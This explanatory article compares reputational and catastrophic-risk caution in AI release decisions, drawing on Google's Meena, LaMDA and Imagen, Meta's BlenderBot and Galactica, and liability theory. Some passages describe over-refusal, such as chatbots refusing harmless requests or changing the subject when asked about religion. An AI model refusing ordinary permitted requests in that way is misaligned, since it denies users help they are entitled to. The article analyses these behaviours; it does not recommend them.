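# Reputational caution and catastrophic-risk caution in AI release decisions

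## Two kinds of caution and why they are confused

A release decision is a developer's choice about whether, when, to whom and with what limits to make an artificial intelligence (AI) model available. Most of the models at issue are large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and then produce text; others produce images or computer code. After training a model, the developer can keep it inside the company, give a few outside testers access, offer it to the public with filters, or publish its files for anyone to download and alter. Developers also revise these choices, later giving more people access or blocking some uses.

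Since about 2020, developers have held back or restricted models for two different reasons. Reputational caution means doing so because a model's output could embarrass the company or make it lose users, advertisers or political goodwill. The model might tell a racist joke, for example, or invent a criminal record for a living person. Catastrophic-risk caution means doing so because the model could contribute to mass casualties, very large economic damage or loss of human control, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon.

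Before 2023, the restraint at Google and Meta was mostly reputational. It collapsed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the public embraced it despite its faults. It is harder to tell whether this collapse also weakened catastrophic-risk caution, partly because people use the same vocabulary for both kinds of caution.

### Motive and severity

"Reputational" describes a motive and "catastrophic-risk" describes the size of a harm, so the two terms are not opposites. People arguing about AI caution tend to conflate whether a company is protecting its own standing or other people's safety with whether the harm is ordinary or catastrophic. These questions have separate answers. Ordinary harm here means harm to individuals or groups below catastrophic scale, such as discrimination, defamation, false information or harassment. Calling a harm ordinary describes only its scale and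 does not imply that it is tolerable or intolerable.

Crossing the two questions gives four combinations. The examples that follow are invented, since real decisions seldom come with the motive attached.

A company might delay a chatbot because a tester got it to insult a religious group and the press office expects a week of hostile headlines. The company is protecting its reputation from an ordinary harm. Most people picture this kind of caution when they hear that a technology company is timid.

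At another company, engineers find that a model for sorting job applications marks down women who have taken career breaks. No journalist has noticed and the customers are content. The engineers hold the model back anyway, because applicants would miss out on jobs they should have got. This is also work on bias, and the engineers do it entirely out of concern for the people harmed.

A third company announces that its new model is too dangerous to release because it could help people build weapons, although in the company's own tests the model provided little that a search engine would not. The announcement cites catastrophic risk, but its motive is publicity, since it makes the model look powerful and pleases investors. In a less cynical case, a company withholds a model that really could help someone make a nerve agent, and does so because its executives dread being named in the inquiry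 afterwards. That decision also comes from concern for reputation, but it still makes the public safer.

Finally, a company finds that its model gives a novice workable help with a pathogen, keeps the model in-house, loses its lead in the market and says little about it.

The nerve-agent case meets both definitions, as many real cases probably do. Motive still matters in such cases because it affects how long the restraint will last. Executives who fear blame will relax when blame becomes less likely, even if the danger has not shrunk.

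The threshold for catastrophe is partly a convention, and California has set one in law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), described it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The act requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to share their assessments of catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) begins its definition of such risk with "a foreseeable and material risk". The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* paraphrases the threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from the development,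 storage, use or deployment of a model. Alongside that threshold, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists three kinds of model behaviour: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human intervention; and evading the control of the developer or user.

The legal threshold of fifty serious injuries is comparable to the toll of a bad train crash, well below the extinction scenarios that dominate public argument. The threshold is defined only by severity, so a developer's reasons for holding a model back don't affect whether a risk meets it.

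### Risk to the institution and risk to the public

Scholars of regulation already had terms for the motives behind caution. *A theory of risk colonization* (Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell, 2006) distinguishes societal risks, which threaten members of society and their environment, from institutional risks, which threaten regulatory organisations or the legitimacy of their rules and methods. The paper is about regulators, but extending its terms to companies seems fair, because a company that tests its own model and decides whether to release it is doing part of a regulator's job and takes the blame if it judges badly. In this wider sense, institutional risk is risk to the organisation that manages a hazard, and societal risk is risk to the people exposed to it.

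The theory describes a loop in which demands for transparency and accountability expose the limits of what any regulator can prevent. That exposure threatens the regulator, and its efforts to manage the threat change which dangers to the public it notices. Writing in the magazine Risk&Regulation (2006), Rothstein remarked that people easily conflate the two kinds of risk, and he gave British examples. Local authorities took down hanging flower baskets although no accidents had occurred. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, developed a category of "societal concerns" for matters such as children's activity centres, which it thought were well managed but which worried the public. He suggested that regulators may pay more attention to a problem when they dread a front-page exposé and less when the public isn't interested. He also allowed that fear for the institution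 can do good if it pushes officials to make more robust decisions.

An AI model's offensive output draws attention more easily than its catastrophic risks do. A screenshot of a chatbot's slur can appear within the hour, but there is no image of an epidemic that a model might later help to start.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, drew a related distinction in auditing. An auditor's primary risk is that a client's accounts contain a material misstatement, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation over it. In *The Risk Management of Everything*, Power (2004) argued that organisations were shifting effort from managing primary risks to defending themselves against secondary ones. His example was university references for students, which had grown blander as their writers protected themselves, until employers discounted them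 and hired consultants to make their own searches. Employers as a group knew less as a result, even though each referee was acting sensibly. Power thought that staff in such a system also lose sight of the primary danger, because they spend so much of their day showing that they complied.

Power traced the practice of managing reputation to 1995, when Shell tried to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil-storage unit, in the North Sea. According to the calculations, disposal at sea was the least harmful option for the environment. Campaigners organised boycotts anyway, above all in Germany, and the company lost money. In Power's account, executives elsewhere learned from this that a firm can handle the primary risk defensibly and still be harmed by the secondary one.

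Power himself also raised the objection that the distinction between primary and secondary risk looks artificial when an organisation's assets are mostly intangible, because its reputation is then most of what it has. An AI company fits that description fairly well. But the two risks merge only for the company's owners. An applicant rejected because of a biased model is harmed whatever happens to the company's brand. Power's own reply was that the distinction survives for individuals inside the organisation who expect to suffer badly if they are blamed, which would include the executive who signs off a release.

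### Why self-protection underweights catastrophe

A company that guards only against its own losses might still protect the public well if it always lost as much as the public did. This condition fails for very large harms, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why. An injurer is "judgment proof" when the damage it causes exceeds what it can pay. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

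In Shavell's model an injurer chooses a level of care with a cost of *x*. More care lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that causes a loss *L*. The best level of care for society minimises

*x + p(x)L*,

the cost of care plus the expected loss. Suppose that the injurer has assets *y*, smaller than *L*, must pay for any accident it causes, and is neutral towards risk. It then minimises

*x + p(x)y*.

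The only change is that *y* has replaced *L*. Each reduction in the probability of an accident is therefore worth less to the injurer than to everyone else, so the injurer takes too little care, or none if its assets are small enough. It may also engage in activities it should avoid. Shavell imagined an electric utility with assets of $100 million building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

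His model contains only one kind of accident. A hypothetical example with two kinds shows what it implies for a company choosing between the two kinds of caution. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion is about to release an AI model. There is a 50% chance that the model's output causes an embarrassment that costs the firm $1 billion, an expected loss of $500 million. There is also a 0.1% chance that the model contributes to $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss from that risk is $1 billion for society but only $100 million for the firm, because the firm can lose no more than the $100 billion it is worth.

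A purely self-interested firm would thus give the embarrassment five times as much weight as the catastrophe, although the catastrophe is the larger expected loss for society. If a perfect safeguard against either risk costs $300 million, the firm will buy the one against embarrassment and come out $200 million ahead. It will decline the one against catastrophe, which would have left society $700 million better off. These figures are illustrative, and the result depends on the firm's value. At $500 billion, the firm would weigh the two risks equally, and at $1 trillion it would bear the whole expected loss from the catastrophe.

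The law can narrow the gap. Shavell's result is strongest under strict liability, where the injurer pays however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, an injurer that takes due care pays nothing. This gives it a stronger incentive, and in the model injurers start to take proper care at asset levels still below the possible loss. But the rule requires a court to determine what due care was, which may be difficult for a kind of accident that has never happened. Insurance is of limited help. A person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise have fallen on somebody else, and so has little reason to buy the insurance. Where insurers cannot observe how careful a client is, coverage may also make the client less careful.

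According to *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution*, insolvent injurers may favour measures that make an accident less likely over measures that make it smaller, because victims bear part of the loss. If that carries over to AI, self-interested developers would probably spend more on preventing misuse than on limiting how far the damage could spread.

This arithmetic assumes a firm that counts only its own losses. The people who run real firms would live through the same epidemic as everyone else, and some of them plainly care about strangers. The arithmetic is a reason to doubt that reputational caution alone would substitute for catastrophic-risk caution, but it cannot show that any particular company lacks catastrophic-risk caution.

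### Why they look alike from outside

Both kinds of caution are called "safety". De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, analysed 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and found that the companies use the word for everything from bias and misuse to catastrophic and existential threats. The companies describe responsibility as shared among themselves, users, governments and civil society, but leave it unclear who answers for harm that has occurred. They also draw comparisons with nuclear power stations and aircraft, which make the whole enterprise sound potentially catastrophic.

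The range of risks is wide partly because of how the researchers chose documents. They took the top 25 search results for each company, using seven terms that included "trust", "harm" and "transparency", and kept relevant documents even if they never mentioned safety. The observation about vocabulary is still plausible, and if it is right, a reader of such documents can't tell which risk a given safeguard is for.

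It is also hard to tell from a company's conduct which kind of caution is behind it. A chatbot may use the same apologetic sentence to decline to write a slur and to decline to explain how to culture a pathogen. Both kinds of caution can lead to over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Delayed releases look alike too. When Google kept a chatbot and an image generator from the public between 2020 and 2022, outsiders saw that the models existed and were unavailable. They would have seen the same thing if Google had feared that the models could help someone make a bioweapon.

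The two kinds of caution often share people and paperwork too. Developers normally release a model with a system card, a document reporting its tests, risks and safeguards, and results on offensive output can appear a few pages from results on weapons. One group of reviewers may handle both. In a statement quoted by De and colleagues, OpenAI described its Safety and Security Committee as responsible for recommendations on "critical safety and security decisions", which does not separate dangers to the company from dangers to the public. A company that abolishes a review step because it blocked too many harmless jokes may also lose the meeting where somebody would have raised concerns about a pathogen.

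### Does "reputational" belittle real harm?

Many researchers who work on discrimination would dislike the term "reputational caution", and with some reason. A model that denies people jobs or links an innocent man's name to a crime harms them. Calling the effort to prevent such harm "reputational" suggests that only the company's image was at stake. Several critics whom De and colleagues cite go further and argue that talk of catastrophe diverts scrutiny from harms that AI is already causing.

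Separating the two questions above resolves much of this. "Reputational" describes a company's motive, not the severity of the harm, and a selfish motive does not make the harm prevented any smaller. The engineers who fixed the application-sorting model were not trying to protect a reputation, but the women concerned would have gained just as much if they had acted from fear of bad press. Calling a harm "ordinary" does not settle its priority either. A modest injury to each of a hundred million users can add up to more harm than a single disaster, and because it is already happening, it does not need to be discounted for being unlikely.

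The complaint is partly right. In everyday speech, people extend the label "reputational" from a company's motive to the work itself, and so describe researchers who study bias as "doing PR". The remedy is to call a decision reputational only when there is evidence that the company made it to protect its reputation, and a model's offensive output is not evidence of that motive.

### Three hypotheses

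Suppose that reputational caution at a company has fallen into discredit. There are three main accounts of what happens to its catastrophic-risk caution.

The spillover hypothesis is that discrediting reputational caution itself weakened catastrophic-risk caution. People who saw a company worry about harmless output may stop listening when it worries about weapons. The company could also remove review steps that served both purposes. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of the loss of credibility. De and colleagues quote a similar concern from Anthropic about legislation, that people will come to associate the regulation needed to guard against catastrophe with burdensome or illogical rules.

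The common-cause hypothesis is that competition weakened both kinds of caution directly, without one affecting the other. A company whose rival has just launched will cut whatever delays its own release, and tests for slurs and tests for cyberattack capability both take time.

Separation is the hypothesis that the two kinds of caution became independent, so that one could loosen while the other held or tightened. It is most plausible where a developer has a separate process for managing catastrophic risk, usually a frontier safety framework. This is a published policy that sets capability thresholds, which are measured levels of a dangerous capability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt. A company with such a framework could let its chatbot swear and still refuse to release a model that crossed a threshold for biological weapons.

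The hypotheses predict different things:

| Evidence | Spillover | Common cause | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Catastrophic-risk caution weakens after reputational caution loses credit | Both weaken when rivals gain ground | One weakens while the other holds or tightens |
| A developer that never had strict content limits | Little weakening, unless discredit spreads from other companies | Weakening under competition all the same | No clear prediction |
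| Reasons that insiders give | Past prudishness, or the loss of a shared review | Rivals' releases and lost time | A distinction between offensive and dangerous output |
| Effect of less competition | Lost credibility does not return by itself | Both cautions recover | Little change in whichever caution has its own rules |

A single company can fit more than one explanation. Competition might first weaken its reputational caution, and that loss might then weaken its caution about catastrophic risk. Google and Meta are difficult cases because ChatGPT's success made their earlier restraint look foolish and gave them a dangerous rival in the same few months. We can't tell from timing alone whether the loss of one kind of caution spread to the other or competition weakened both directly. Companies that loosened their content limits later, or that had few to begin with, make better comparisons.

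## Google's unreleased chatbot and image generator, 2020–2022

### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. The company expected it to improve by talking to them. Within a day, hostile users had got Tay to call for a race war and suggest that Hitler was right, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised publicly on 25 March (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

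According to Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), staff had built filters, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay before its release. The company already had a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with some 40 million users. Peter Lee, who wrote the apology, blamed a coordinated attack on a weakness that his team had overlooked. He still believed that getting AI right takes repeated trials with many people, often in public, and wrote that Microsoft would try to learn from them without offending anyone.

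Other large companies apparently drew a more cautious lesson from Tay. *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, a January 2023 Washington Post report also carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, described the technology giants as "skittish" since Tay and similar debacles. Reporters brought up Tay when Google withheld a chatbot in 2020, and again when it defended its caution in 2022. The connection is mostly theirs, and Google's 2020 announcement does not mention Tay. It is still plausible, because Tay's tweets did ordinary harm to the people they insulted and embarrassed one of the world's largest companies in less than 24 hours.

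### Meena

Google announced the chatbot Meena in January 2020. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) described a model with 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Google trained it on 341 gigabytes of text from public social media conversations. Paid online raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, compared with 86% for people. Mitsuku, a prize-winning rival, scored 56%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world*.

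Adiwardana and Luong wrote that Google was not releasing a demo of the chatbot because of the challenges of "safety and bias". They added that Google was weighing the risks and benefits of releasing the model's checkpoint, the file that holds its trained parameters, and might do so within months to help other researchers.

A company worried about dangerous misuse would normally be more reluctant to release the checkpoint than the demo. A demo runs on the company's own computers, so the company can filter it, monitor its use and switch it off. The company cannot recall a checkpoint once people have copied it, and anyone who has the file can remove the filters. A company worried about embarrassment would be more reluctant to release the demo, because it carries the company's name and the public can share screenshots of its mistakes, whereas a university laboratory would mostly use the checkpoint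 to write papers. Google's readiness to consider releasing the checkpoint while ruling out the demo therefore fits reputational caution better than catastrophic-risk caution. This is only weak evidence, because Google might have restricted the file to researchers it trusted, and a model that could barely hold a conversation had little potential for misuse.

### What "safety" meant for LaMDA

Google announced Meena's successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes the model's technical details. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena, and Google trained it on 1,024 specialised chips for nearly 58 days.

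The researchers wrote three groups of safety objectives, which they described as rules that LaMDA's responses should never violate. They derived these objectives from the AI Principles Google published in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon drone contract and consumers objected to a Google system that called restaurants without saying it was a machine.

- **Risks of harm.** LaMDA should not promote self-harm, violence or dangerous goods, explain how to carry out harmful activities, or reveal personal information that would help a fraudster. It should also avoid medical and financial advice, sexually explicit descriptions and gratuitous swearing.
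- **Unjust impacts.** LaMDA should not produce slurs, dehumanising comparisons, claims that one group is inferior to another, or calls for the subjugation of a group.
- **Misinformation.** LaMDA should not repeat debunked theories, contradict expert consensus or deny atrocities. It should not take a position for or against a political party or candidate either.

None of these rules specifically concerns catastrophic misuse. The list does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. It does mention weapons in a line about regulated goods, along with alcohol, gambling, tobacco and fireworks. The closest rules prohibit content that could directly facilitate "serious and immediate harm" and instructions for harmful activities such as human trafficking and violent assault. Those rules would presumably forbid a recipe for nerve gas, but the researchers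 wrote them with smaller crimes in mind and named malicious uses of LaMDA as a topic for future research.

One example shows how the rules worked on a dangerous request. When someone asked how to poison his girlfriend, the model without safety training began discussing how hard poisoning is to prove and which poison he had in mind. After the training, LaMDA told him not to poison her and asked what the problem was. Murder is a very grave harm, but it counts as ordinary here because of its scale.

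To score LaMDA against the rules, Google had people hold about 8,000 conversations with it. Some chatted naturally, some raised sensitive topics and some tried to provoke the model into breaking the rules. Three raters then judged each response. A response passed if, for every objective, at least two of the three saw no violation. Of the 48,348 responses they labelled, about 6,500, or 14%, were unsafe. Raters marked 5,570 for harm, 2,560 for bias and 1,260 for misinformation, some for more than one of these.

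"Harm" in that count covers the whole first group of rules, from self-harm to swearing and stock tips, so we can't tell from the figures how many responses were dangerous. The score also doesn't measure severity. A response containing a gratuitous obscenity and one explaining how to assault someone would both receive zero. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that their scale was coarse, and called merging all the objectives into one number a key limitation. A developer could raise such a score substantially by cleaning up the model's language, without reducing the help it gives to someone planning a poisoning.

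The researchers used the ratings to fine-tune LaMDA, which means training it further on a smaller, selected set of examples. They taught it to predict how raters would judge a candidate reply. The system then produced several candidates, discarded those with a poor predicted safety score and chose the best of the rest. The researchers also used these predictions to select 800,000 good turns of dialogue from 2.5 million in the original training data, and trained the model on those.

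They tested the result on 1,458 turns from the provocative conversations, which they had kept out of training:

| Version of the model | Responses that passed on safety | Factual responses traceable to a known source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, no fine-tuning | 84.8% | 45.0% |
| 8 billion parameters, no fine-tuning | 87.5% | 47.1% |
| 137 billion parameters, no fine-tuning | 88.0% | 57.9% |
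| 137 billion parameters, fully fine-tuned | 95.2% | 73.2% |

The last column comes from a separate set of 784 turns. Fine-tuning for quality and safety produced most of the improvement there, raising the largest model's share from 57.9% to 67.9%. Teaching LaMDA to look up its claims with a search tool produced the rest. Making the model larger did little for safety, but fine-tuning cut the failure rate from 12% to just under 5%.

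The 5% violation rate came from prompts by people trying to cause violations, so ordinary users would probably have seen fewer. But a public launch would also have attracted people trying to cause them, as Tay's did. The other column may have been more worrying for a search company, because more than a quarter of the responses that made factual claims still could not be traced to a source. Human raters with access to a search tool did better than LaMDA on both measures. The researchers described the model as a recipe for future products rather than a finished product.

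In August 2022, Google let consumers use a limited version of LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reported that the app restricted users to a set of structured scenarios. These left less room for provocation and kept most of the model's abilities out of reach. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer who had come to believe that LaMDA was sentient, said Google had planned a full release for the end of 2022. If he was right, Google had begun to relax its caution before ChatGPT appeared, but he is the only source for the claim.

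### Imagen

Google treated its image generator in much the same way, but explained its reasons at greater length. In May 2022, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) introduced Imagen, which turns a written description into a picture. A language model first encodes the description as numbers. A second model, trained to remove random noise from images, then starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a matching picture emerges. In the researchers' tests, people preferred Imagen's pictures to those from OpenAI's DALL-E 2, both for quality and for fit with the description.

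The researchers published their method but did not release the code or a public demo. They gave several reasons but did not rank them, so the rough order of severity used here is a matter of judgement.

| Stated ground | What could go wrong | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Someone makes a degrading fake picture of a real person | Serious for the victim, usually one person at a time |
| Misinformation | A false picture circulates as news | Usually modest, with the widest possible reach |
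| Training data scraped from the web | The model reproduces pornography, slurs and stereotypes, and uses people's pictures without their consent | Modest for each person, spread over very many |
| The model's own stereotypes | Pictures favour lighter skin and show professions along Western gender lines | Small in each picture, larger in aggregate |
| Poor pictures of people | Users get unconvincing results | Mainly a defect in the product |

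The evidence for these concerns varied. The concern about data was specific. Imagen was trained on about 460 million image-caption pairs from Google's internal collections and about 400 million from LAION-400M, a public dataset in which an outside audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Saharia and colleagues based their findings on skin tone and gender on what they called small-scale internal assessments, and left a proper study for later. They offered no tests for harassment or misinformation and noted only that people can use image generators maliciously.

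These are all ordinary harms, and the researchers did not argue that any of them could lead to a catastrophe, such as a fake photograph starting a war. They did not mention Google's reputation either, and almost all the reasons they gave concern people outside the company. The motive is still uncertain, since companies tend to give their most respectable reasons in public. However, the paper also reports unflattering findings about Google's own product, which a company concerned only with its image would prefer to leave out. The researchers may well have cared about the stereotypes while executives worried about headlines, and both concerns would have led to the same decision.

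### What Google's restraint still prevented

Other developers soon made similar tools available. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and at first gave access only to people from a waiting list. It let in many more over the summer and dropped the list in late September. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, so it could block prompts and close the accounts of people who broke its rules. In August 2022, the start-up Stability AI published the trained parameters of Stable Diffusion, which let anyone with a good home computer run the model and disable its safety filter. Its developers had trained it on data from LAION, the organisation whose earlier dataset had given Google a reason to withhold Imagen.

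After August, keeping Imagen private did little to stop harassment or misinformation. A person could fabricate a picture of an ex-partner with Stable Diffusion, without any company monitoring them. Imagen might have produced a more convincing picture, so withholding it still had a small benefit.

The argument from stereotypes held up better. That harm arises from ordinary use, without anyone intending it, and grows with the number of users. Google could have put Imagen in front of far more people than Stability AI could, so withholding it still kept many skewed pictures out of circulation. A rival's release gives a company good reason to stop worrying about what determined wrongdoers will do with its own model, but much less reason to stop worrying about the harm from ordinary use.

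Google's brand also remained protected, because Stability AI's release put no offensive pictures under Google's name. Once a rival has released a comparable model, restraint therefore does less to reduce societal risk but can still reduce institutional risk. Restraint that continues unchanged after such a release is some evidence that the company is protecting itself, or that it is worried about harms in ordinary use. In Google's case, the evidence covers only the few months between August and ChatGPT's success, a short time for a large company to reconsider a decision.

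### Evidence about Google's motives

Google's executives spoke to staff in different terms from those its researchers used in public writing. At a company-wide meeting in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's launch, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had had LaMDA for a while. CNBC reported the exchange, and other outlets repeated its account. According to Entrepreneur, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, answered that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk". Gizmodo added that Dean and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, feared that a chatbot's mistakes would make people trust Google's other products less. Dean also raised bias, toxicity and safety, and complained that some competitors' systems "make stuff up".

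The meeting is strong evidence that reputation mattered, because executives who wanted to sound noble would have given a different reason. But they were also reassuring anxious employees, and protecting a valuable brand is a more flattering explanation than having been slow. The concern wasn't purely selfish either, because protecting the reputation of a product that people use because they trust it partly means protecting those people. Someone who asks a search engine about a drug dose and gets an invented answer is hurt before the company is.

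Employees who disliked the caution gave a similar account. The Washington Post interviewed six current and former employees of Google and Meta, some of them anonymously. It reported that some of the frustration inside Google came from a sense that the company never turned its best technology into products because it feared bad publicity, for example if a model showed bias. Frustrated engineers may have been too quick to blame this fear, but Dean, who defended the policy, also named reputation as a reason for it.

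Two prominent insiders have since said much the same. Noam Shazeer, who helped to invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models, worked on LaMDA and left Google before the paper appeared. In interviews in 2023, he said large companies could not launch anything fun because of brand risk. By then he was running Character.AI, a chatbot start-up that benefited from the idea that large companies were timid. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said at Stanford in December 2025 that Google had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things" (Stanford eCorner, *Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025). By then ChatGPT had shown that the public would forgive such mistakes, which made the old fear seem sillier than it may have been at the time.

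Brin spoke of "dumb things," not of a fear of what people might do with a capable chatbot. The other accounts of the chatbots from this period do not describe a fear of mass casualties or loss of control either. Google's later change of course therefore offers only limited evidence about the spillover hypothesis, because the LaMDA and Imagen decisions involved very little catastrophic-risk caution that could have weakened.

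Google may also have had reasons that had little to do with either kind of caution. The Philadelphia Inquirer listed two. A chatbot's single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of search results, so a successful chatbot could have cost Google money. It could also have increased the company's liability for harmful or plagiarised answers. A former Google researcher added that the company did not want the responsibility of giving one authoritative answer where it had previously offered a choice of links.

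Brin gave underinvestment as a third explanation. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, but he said the company did not take it seriously enough or spend enough on computing power to build larger models.

None of these explanations accounts for the whole pattern. Advertising may explain why Google kept a chatbot out of search, but Google also withheld Imagen, which did not compete with search results. Underinvestment may explain why Google did not build a better LaMDA sooner, but not why it restricted the existing model to structured scenarios. Liability fits both cases, since images can also defame people and infringe copyright, but it is hard to separate from reputation because a lawsuit threatens both money and standing.

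Google probably held back for a combination of these reasons. Timnit Gebru, who had helped to lead Google's Ethical AI team, told the Washington Post that the company had lacked a strong enough business incentive to risk its reputation. On this view, even a small risk was enough to stop a launch because Google expected to gain little from one. A chatbot might even have lost Google money by undercutting search advertising. ChatGPT changed that calculation by threatening Google's main business whether or not Google launched anything. Within weeks, Google had issued an internal "code red" and proposed faster reviews. The speed of the change suggests that Google had been cautious in large part because it lost little by waiting.

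### The dispute over Gebru's paper

Withholding a model can protect both the company and the public. A company can also withhold information about a model's faults, which can protect the company but doesn't benefit the public. Critics accused Google of doing this, most famously when Gebru left in December 2020.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Gebru had co-written with colleagues inside and outside Google, argued that ever larger language models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudices from unchecked text, and produce fluent prose that readers mistake for a sign of understanding. Google's managers asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She set conditions for staying, and Google ended her employment. She says Google fired her, and the Washington Post also described it that way.

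Google said that it had accepted her resignation. Dean told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that they had ignored relevant research on making models more efficient and less biased. These are ordinary objections for a reviewer to make, and the dispute may have been only about scholarly standards and procedure. But demanding that authors who criticise an industry write more about its progress can serve both scholarship and public relations, and an outsider cannot easily tell which purpose came first.

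A Reuters report later that month, based on internal documents and interviews with researchers, suggested a wider practice. It described a "sensitive topics" review that required Google's researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or politics. Reuters also found that managers had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast Google's technology in a negative light. A company has legitimate reasons to have lawyers review research that uses personal data, but asking for a kinder tone is harder to justify as protection for anyone except the company.

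Protecting the brand can therefore suppress research on harm, and at Google in 2020 it probably did so to some degree. Evidence of a danger to the public also threatened the institution, as it did for the regulators that Rothstein and colleagues described. The people who studied harm at Google had little say over releases. "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting," Gebru said of her team. Google's reluctance to launch chatbots should not, then, be treated as a policy that its ethics researchers had imposed.

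The suppression was far from complete. *Stochastic Parrots* appeared in 2021, and Google's own researchers kept publishing awkward findings about their models. Thoppilan and colleagues cited *Stochastic Parrots* in their discussion of bias, and Saharia and colleagues cited it when explaining why they considered Imagen unsuitable for public use.

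## Meta from BlenderBot and Galactica to its frontier framework

Meta, Facebook's parent company, was more willing than Google to let the public talk to its language models. On 5 August 2022 it opened a demo of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that could search the internet and remember earlier conversations. The bot's replies soon included antisemitic tropes and denials that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 election, as Meyer (2022) reported in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*. Microsoft had withdrawn Tay within a day for similar output, but Meta kept BlenderBot online.

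Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental AI research, defended the decision in a note that Meta (2022) added to its launch announcement. She called the replies painful to see and argued that building a robust chatbot required public demos. Users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 messages as inappropriate, or about 290. That count probably misses many inappropriate messages, because only a quarter of participants gave any feedback and people who deliberately get a chatbot to produce a slur are more likely to post a screenshot than to report it.

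As precautions, Meta had limited the demo to adults in the United States and made them agree not to provoke offensive remarks deliberately. The age limit protected children, but the agreement mostly protected Meta by shifting the blame for a slur to the user. Meta gave the weights (the trained parameters) of the largest, 175-billion-parameter version only to approved researchers and institutions. Google had considered giving researchers Meena's weights without offering a demo. A public demo with restricted weights suits a company that worries about misuse more than embarrassment. But Meta also wanted the demo because it planned to use the conversations to improve its chatbots.

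### LeCun's complaint about caution

ChatGPT came out less than four months later and made BlenderBot look like a missed opportunity. In January 2023 Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told a business forum that BlenderBot had been boring "because it was made safe". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he blamed Meta for being "overly careful about content moderation", for example by having the chatbot change the subject when a user asked about religion. ChatGPT, by contrast, would write a prayer for a rabbi to deliver to Congress.

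Meta's launch announcement partly supports LeCun's explanation. In it, Meta described the chatbot's changes of subject and accepted that safety might make it less engaging in the short term. But BlenderBot had also produced antisemitic remarks, so the caution apparently made it dull without making it safe. There is also a competing explanation. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, pointed out that OpenAI had spent two years collecting people's ratings of its models' answers. Training on such ratings improves a chatbot on every subject, including harmless ones. LeCun's explanation was kinder to Meta's engineers because it attributed the failure to policy rather than the quality of the model. His remark is good evidence of how a senior figure at Meta had come to see caution, but weaker evidence of why BlenderBot failed.

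An anonymous person familiar with Meta's internal deliberations described the approval process to the same reporters. Before launching a product or publishing research, employees had to answer questions about the risks of publicising their work, including how outsiders could misinterpret it. Public relations staff reviewed some projects, as did compliance experts, who checked that products followed Meta's 2011 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission on handling user data.

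The public relations review looks almost purely like reputational caution, though the description of it comes from one person. The privacy check differs because it protects users, whatever the company's reason for doing it. An engineer waiting for approval has little reason to distinguish between the two reviews, and after ChatGPT's launch some employees circulated memos urging Meta to speed up the whole process. As the source described them, neither review concerned catastrophic risk.

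### What Galactica got wrong

Meta's other public experiment of 2022, Galactica, went worse. Released on 15 November, it was a language model meant to help scientists summarise research, solve problems and draft articles. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) report in *Galactica* that they trained it on 106 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Research papers supplied 83% of these, and the rest included computer code, chemical formulas and protein sequences. The model scored 68.2% on a test of recalling equations, against 49.0% for the latest version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

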